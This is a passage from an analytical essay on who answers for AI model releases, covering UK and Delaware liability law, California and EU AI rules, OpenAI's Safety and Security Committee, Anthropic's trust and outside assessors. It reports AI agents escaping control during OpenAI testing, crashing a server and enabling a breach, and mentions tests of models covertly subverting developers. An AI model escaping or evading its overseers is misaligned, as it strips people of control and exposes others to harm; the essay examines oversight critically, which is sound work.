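Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms, liability depends less on what a manager knew than on what the manager did to prevent a breach. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. A regulator can penalise the manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and that the manager did not take the steps someone in the post could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Parliament originally passed a law requiring managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped that requirement in 2016.

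Under this test, an executive who never asked about an obvious danger can be at fault for not asking. The fine has no upper limit, and the regulators can ban a person from the industry. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can also be charged with a separate criminal offence, which carries up to seven years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew of the risk and behaved far below the standard reasonably expected. There are no publicly known convictions for this offence.

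The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime was improving individual behaviour. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey had no comparison group.

There have been few enforcement cases, but two of the penalties bear closely on sign-off. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank was properly managing its main technology supplier, including checking that the supplier was ready to run the system. Abarca relied on an assurance without testing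 it, and an AI executive could easily do the same with a statement that safeguards are "sufficient".

Regulators penalised Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, twice. In 2018 they fined him £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous complaint. They later fined and banned him for approving a letter to the regulator that misdescribed his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Other people had drafted the letter, but Staley knew the facts when he approved it. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

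Fines like these are small for a bank's chief executive, though a ban can end a career. The small number of cases could mean that managers now behave well, or that regulators can seldom prove misconduct. One clear advantage of the regime is that each manager's responsibilities are on file before anything goes wrong, so the regulator knows from the start who was responsible. Outsiders examining an OpenAI release don't have that information.

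### Oversight under Delaware law

Executives can also be personally liable under American company law, though mostly for ignoring a problem and rarely for judging it badly. The duty of oversight concerns whether directors monitored the company at all, whereas *Van Gorkom* was about directors who made one decision carelessly. This duty matters for OpenAI because its business arm, OpenAI Group PBC, is a Delaware corporation.

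Directors' duty of oversight comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case, in which a healthcare company had paid large penalties over its dealings with doctors. Chancellor William Allen called a claim that directors breached this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Under the standard the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in 2006, directors are liable if they made no attempt to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they had one and consciously ignored it. Shareholders must show bad faith, so an honest mistake isn't enough.

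*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the leading example of a claim that survived a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no food-safety committee and no regular procedure for receiving food-safety information. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was essential to a company that sold only food. The parties later settled for $60 million.

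In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. An officer must look for and report serious problems within their own area, which for a chief executive is normally the whole company. McDonald's shareholders had alleged that David Fairhurst, its global head of human resources, ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. In March the court dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings.

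OpenAI would easily pass the first part of the *Caremark* test, since it has a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a board committee and written reports. The second part, which concerns ignored warnings, poses a greater risk. If the SAG warned in writing that a model's safeguards were failing, and the chief executive neither acted nor told the board, shareholders could cite the document as a warning the executive ignored. If the executive read it, disagreed for honest reasons and explained why, the shareholders would probably have no case. Delaware law therefore gives an executive good reason to respond to a dissent, but little reason to agree with it.

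Shareholder derivative suits against an executive do little for victims, because shareholders bring them on the company's behalf and any money normally goes to the company. A family harmed by a dangerous model would have to sue under some other law.

### What the new AI laws add

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It must also cover the internal governance for carrying out these processes.

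The law does not require a particular person to conduct the review or sign the decision. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It does not have to name who approved the release or include a committee's recommendation.

A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow its framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, or omits a required document or incident report. The company pays the penalty, and only the attorney general can sue. Even for the smallest company subject to these penalties, the maximum per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

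A company can also reduce its exposure by promising less. It may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not the older Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the Californian law. The state could therefore most clearly penalise OpenAI for breaking promises in the newer document, such as by releasing a model whose residual risk exceeded acceptable levels or by not documenting why it had accepted a risk. A penalty would be harder to base on the Preparedness Framework's commitment to halt development of a Critical model. The ban on misleading statements might still apply to both frameworks.

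SB 53 could affect executives personally in a less direct way. Large developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. A chief executive who had received these reports would find it hard to plead ignorance in a Delaware court. Delaware judges also treat knowingly breaking the law for profit as bad faith, so an executive who deliberately breached the framework might be at greater risk from shareholder lawsuits than from the attorney general.

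New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has yet enforced it. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the release decision itself could have been an offence. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's, requiring a published framework and placing penalties on the company. Illinois has a similar law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

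The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on who should do what. Before putting a model on the market, a developer that signs the Code must decide whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable and justify the decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. It must also assign responsibility for those risks at every level. The board or an equivalent body oversees the risks, named functions manage them, others support and monitor those functions, and someone provides internal or external assurance.

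The Code is voluntary, and it assigns work without making individuals personally liable. Fines come from the EU's AI Act, which binds developers whether or not they sign the Code. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. OpenAI assigns compliance with the Code to OpenAI Ireland Limited and compliance with California's law to another subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC. It doesn't name an individual as responsible for either.

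| Law | Who pays | For what | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 906 (US) | The certifying officer | Wilful false certification | $5 million and 20 years in prison |
| Senior Managers Regime (UK) | The responsible manager | Not taking reasonable steps | Unlimited fine and a ban |
| SB 53 (California) | The company | Breaking its framework, misleading statements, missing documents or reports | $1 million per violation |
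| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | The company | Similar breaches | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| AI Act (EU) | The company | Breaching the duties on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine would be €300 million. Any board would care about a fine that large, and it could pass some of the cost on to the chief executive by cutting their pay. But the board would have to choose to do so, and OpenAI's directors have had difficulty disciplining their chief executive.

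### California's case against OpenAI

No penalty under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models was publicly known by late November 2026. The most important enforcement action so far is Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The suit claims public nuisance and unfair competition, the latter based partly on what OpenAI told people. CBS News reported that Bonta alleges the company assured the public that it was testing its agents under strict controls while it missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

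The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It also lists 100 unnamed "Does", which lets the state add defendants later, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. An executive could in principle be among them, but nothing so far suggests that Bonta intends this. When he subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn, he spoke of the "moral and legal responsibility" of companies (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

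Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two organisations, the total would be only $400,000. Counting every misleading statement separately could make it far higher. His other demands are probably more serious for OpenAI. He wants a judge to order changes to how the company works and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

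The case might show how approval works, even though it isn't about a release that an executive approved, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times.

California may soon tighten the law. In the same week as the suit, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed licensed auditors, whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, and a 48-hour deadline for companies to report critical incidents, down from 15 days. The measures listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* would add duties for companies and auditors, but none would make a named executive answer for a release. If the law also required each transparency report to name the approver and give the safety committee's view,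 SB 53's existing penalty for misleading statements could apply to a false entry.

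## Whether anyone else can stop a release

Fines and lawsuits come after a release, when people may already have misused the model. On a third view, the executive's approval is therefore valuable only if a body independent of the executive can see the same evidence and stop the release.

Even a careful, honest executive can receive an incomplete summary, as NASA's senior managers did before the Challenger launch. An engineer whose managers have stopped listening needs somewhere else to take an objection.

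The power to refuse a release can also influence an executive even if nobody uses it. Suppose delaying a launch to finish the tests would be one-fifth as bad for the executive as a refusal after the company has announced the launch. The executive then does better to finish the tests whenever the chance of refusal is above 20%. That chance depends on how likely the other body is to notice that the tests are unfinished, so a veto would change little if that body had no access to the evidence.

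### Internal audit and ethics boards

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, describes what such bodies might look like inside an AI company. It adapts a scheme that banks and other large firms use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the teams that build a product, who manage its risks day to day. The second line is risk managers and compliance staff, who advise and challenge those teams. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board.

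OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) fits best in the second line. It challenges the product teams, but the chief executive or a designate appoints it and receives its advice. A company could have an excellent group of this kind and still have nobody to tell the board if the executive ignores its advice.

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues for filling that gap. Auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He concedes that they would add friction, that senior management could capture them, and that their usefulness depends on their ability to spot bad practices. His auditors also have no veto, so if they discovered that an executive had approved five releases without opening a report, the board would have to act.

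A body that rules on releases would be closer to an ethics board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, describes several choices in designing one, including its legal structure, its members, its resources and whether its decisions are binding.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, shows why it matters whether a board's vote is binding. In 2022 eight of the 12 members of its AI ethics board voted against even a limited police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the company announced that it was developing such drones for schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The embarrassment of losing them apparently influenced the company more than the vote had. Members can resign only once, and resigning works only if the public learns why they left.

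### Columbia and the independent authority

NASA had its own safety staff when it lost a second space shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing all seven crew members, because insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that safety representatives had attended the relevant meetings but had accepted the analysis without questioning it independently. The board attributed this mainly to how the safety organisation was set up. The organisation depended on the shuttle programme for money and could not do its own detailed analyses, so pressure over cost and schedule could influence its judgments without anyone intending it.

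The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers of them, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs. Given the repeated waivers before Challenger, control over waivers was probably its most important power, because a manager who wanted to fly with a known fault would need permission from someone who gained nothing from the flight.

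NASA set up a version of this under its chief engineer in 2005. Within about a year, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, had reorganised it so that authority ran through the engineering chiefs at NASA's centres. The chiefs were still outside the programmes, but closer to the work and the people doing it. A disagreement could go up to the administrator, who made the final decision.

Griffin soon used it. At a review in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both opposed launching Discovery because more foam might come off its fuel tank. Griffin launched anyway on 4 July, and the crew returned safely. The two men had recorded their objections but did not fight the decision, because they thought the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

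NASA's reform did more to inform the executive than to limit what he could do. A strict holder of the third view would say that NASA had again failed to create a body that could refuse a launch. That seems too harsh, because the objection reached the person making the decision, who answered it with reasons and took responsibility in public. None of this had happened with Challenger. But one safe flight can't show that Griffin judged the risk correctly.

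### What OpenAI's board committee may do

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose position has changed considerably since its creation. In 2024, IT Pro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"* described a committee led by four directors, including Altman, that would make recommendations to the board. OpenAI still listed Altman as a member that August, when Zico Kolter joined, so the committee initially included the chief executive it was meant to oversee.

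Altman left the committee that September, and Kolter took over as chair. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee shared the power to delay a release with the full board, and its members would learn about safety tests from briefings by company leaders and regular contact with the safety teams.

The SSC's legal position improved in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed, on conditions, not to object. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the corporation's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The SSC remained a committee of the board of the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025),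 Delaware's attorney general said the SSC could stop the release of a new product.

These conditions go further than Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which lets the SSC review decisions but leaves reversing them to the full board. A year later, OpenAI had still not revised the framework to reflect the conditions, so an employee who consulted it would be misinformed about who can stop a launch.

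Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that have followed the restructuring, says the agreements also provide for the SSC to have a contractual right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security. This could be much stronger than a power to halt releases, because a release would have to wait until the committee approved it. If the committee can only halt releases, a release goes ahead unless members find a problem in time.

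OpenAI has not published the contract or defined which actions relate to "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell how far the right extends. It might cover every new model or only those that raise a serious concern.

### What the committee has done

Soon after the agreements, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays until certain conditions were met, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, also quoted when the Bangladeshi news agency UNB carried the interview, thought Kolter was a good choice but said the commitments might end up as "just words on paper".

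Kolter testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying there were two occasions "where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by requesting more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted.

Kolter's court testimony is the best evidence that someone outside OpenAI's management has slowed its releases. Its mundane details are consistent with real oversight, where most delays come from requests for more data. But the testimony is hard to interpret because he did not publicly identify the models or say how long they were delayed, and the total number of reviews is unknown. OpenAI would have had no reason to resist a two-week delay, for example, if it had already planned to take three more weeks.

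Kolter's word "requested" understates the committee's power under the agreements, which let it require safeguards, including a halt. The difference has not mattered so far because OpenAI complied, but it would if an executive refused.

The committee's role in the decision to release Astra is unclear. OpenAI didn't mention the SSC when it announced the model's Critical designation or in its launch-day safety overview. If the right of approval covers major releases, the members must have approved this one; otherwise, they may only have declined to object. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, also doesn't report any role for the committee in withholding GPT-6.1 Astra.

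The Hugging Face breach is a harder test, because the committee's remit includes development as well as release. The power to stop a release is little help against a model that escapes before anyone has proposed releasing it. OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it was not required. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, before the attack. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside the company knows whether the SSC heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

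### Whether the committee is independent enough

The same lawyers were fairly positive at first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. By September 2026, their main worry was that the committee lacked the means to use its powers.

The SSC's members are part-time directors. The agreements oblige the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone employed to help it oversee the business. The Foundation had hired people to give away money and still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". That description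 leaves out the non-profit's power to stop the corporation's products, though Taylor was answering a question about research staff and may have been speaking loosely.

The objection about staff seems the most serious. Columbia's investigators found the same weakness in safety officials who could attend every meeting but lacked the means to do their own analysis. A director with a few days a month can ask good questions about a safety case but can't rerun an experiment. If the company gives a wrong but plausible answer, the director will probably accept it.

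The boards also overlap. Until September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of the corporation that the Foundation is supposed to control. Two directors added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the business, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), so it also gains financially when the company does well. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that non-profit control was "illusory" because the Foundation had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about delays weakens that claim but does not refute it.

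Paul Christiano's appointment answered part of the complaint. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a condition that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, would not serve on the corporation's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the SSC, and would attend the corporation's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. This gave the Foundation its second director who does not serve on the corporation's board.

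Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government, so he can probably recognise a weak safety argument without help. He was also once a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic. When he joined the SSC, he still held a government advisory post, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. His recusal protects the government's work from his conflict of interest but leaves the government with one fewer expert to evaluate models.

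In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warned that these figures were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

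By that standard the SSC's record is still thin, since the public evidence of its delays comes from one witness in a lawsuit that OpenAI did not start. The committee could publish how many releases it has reviewed, delayed and refused without revealing anything dangerous. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to describe, in the annual report that the agreements require, how the committee had used its powers.

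### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave a different kind of power to its outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors, with the number rising in stages to a majority.

The trustees don't approve releases. Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust, but the trust couldn't refuse the release. The trust also had to be consulted on changes to the policy, but only the board's approval was required.

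Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, but the trust's strongest power comes from its shares. Trustees who thought a release was reckless could press their elected directors to intervene, or elect different ones later. That may influence a company's general direction, but it would be far too slow to stop a release that is only days away. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

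On paper, the SSC has the stronger power, but the trust has the better guarantee of information, because under a 2024-style rule the board and the trust must receive the safety reports themselves, not just a briefing. A company that combined the SSC's power with that rule would come closer to meeting the third view's standard than either arrangement does.

### Assessors, auditors and governments

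The outside bodies that recently gained access to AI companies can mostly learn and report, but they cannot block a release. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower than that promise, according to the terms thezvi quoted.

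| Assessor | What it examines | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Needs confirmation before publishing what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
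| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the question most relevant to sign-off. The closest is a second study by Transluce, which would cover how test results inform release decisions. Both sides intend to run it in early 2027. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, has described seeing auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more.

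A first pilot was unlikely to deliver everything, and METR may set its own priorities within the agreed scope. OpenAI has been consistent about the purpose of outside assessments. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described them as a way to confirm claims about safety or add evidence to them. An assessor in that role can't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model that the company has described accurately, though it can embarrass a company that makes a false claim.

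OpenAI presented the November agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the accord in September 2026. The Associated Press reported, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These provisions resemble Schuett's scheme, but the accord is voluntary. A company that overrode its auditor would be breaking its commitment but probably not the law, and the auditor could not delay the release.

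Audits also vary widely in what they establish. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, has tried to make these differences visible with a framework for auditing frontier developers. The framework has four levels of assurance and ties credible audits to deep access, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Labeling audits by level would at least stop a company from presenting a short review of its documents as a full investigation.

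Governments have more power in principle, but neither the US nor the EU approves models before release. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the US government had looked at Astra beforehand and had not asked for any changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) explains why this is less reassuring than it might be. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give agencies up to 30 days' access before a broad release, but the order expressly creates no licensing or pre-release approval. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified process. An official who found a serious danger could warn OpenAI and perhaps alarm the White House, but could not use the order to block a release.

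The European Commission has more power, but it applies after a model is released. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself if a company's documentation is inadequate or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert. It can demand access to the model or its source code. The EU's AI Act also lets it ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company for not complying. This could work for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can switch it off, but it would do little about a model whose weights anyone can already download.

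| Body | Power over a release | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Can delay or block | Before release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No direct power; elects directors | Informed before release, under the 2024 policy |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Can advise and, within limits, publish | During training and internal use |
| External auditor under the White House Accord | No enforceable power to block or delay | Depends on the company |
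| US government agencies | Can advise | Up to 30 days before release, if the company agrees |
| European Commission | Can order evaluation and seek withdrawal | After release |

The SSC is the only body in the table that can block a release in advance, and the only one made up of the company's own overseers.

### When the outside check becomes a formality

Defenders of executive approval can reply that a second body may also approve releases without assessing them independently. On paper, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) met the third view's requirements when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX, since it was independent of Boeing and could stop the aircraft from flying. But Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the agency's behalf, and in 2019 an international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA had not known enough about the aircraft's new flight-control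 software to assess it independently. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

AI overseers depend on companies for information in much the same way. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, said in testimony for the Musk trial that her board had lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News. The board had greater legal powers than any body in the table and used them to dismiss the chief executive, but it doubted that it knew enough to use them well.

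Outside evaluators can avoid some of their dependence on the company. According to MINT Research, Google DeepMind researchers have described a form of testing in which the company can't see the evaluator's questions, so it can't prepare a model for them. This would make test scores harder to manipulate, but the company would still choose which model to submit, and the evaluator wouldn't learn from the test what the company's employees are worried about.

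Speed is another problem. Even Transluce's six-week assessment is longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's announcement that Astra might have Critical capability and the model's release. Having assessors work inside the company during training is a sensible answer, and may be the best feature of the November agreements. But the model can still change after they examine it and before it is released.

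Even without corruption, overseers may come to see things as the company does. The people best able to judge a frontier model have usually worked for a developer or might want to. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but an assessor still has a conflict of interest when its client might buy it, because a harsh report could lose the assessor's owners a lucrative future offer.

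A further objection is that adding a second check can make whoever does the first one less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that guards at nuclear sites may each pay less attention because they expect the others to notice an intruder. Suppose an executive working alone would stop 70% of the unsafe models that reach them, and an outside body would stop half of the rest. If both work at full effort, only 15% get through. If the executive relaxes because of the outside body and stops just 30%, then 35% get through, compared with 30% with the executive alone.

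These objections are good reasons to distrust a purely formal veto. They are a weaker argument for leaving the decision to the executive, who also depends on summaries, has little time and is surrounded by people who want to launch. In the case of the 737 MAX, the regulator relied too heavily on Boeing, but few people concluded that Boeing should certify its own aircraft without a regulator.

The SSC could reduce most of these weaknesses without a new law. It could hire a small technical staff who answer to the Foundation, receive the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports at the same time as the SAG, and speak to dissenting employees without asking management first. It could also require the executive to give a written decision with reasons before the committee gives its own view, so that the committee's review doesn't make the executive less careful. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys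 general already oblige the company to pay for the staff that the Foundation reasonably needs, so the committee would mainly have to ask for them.
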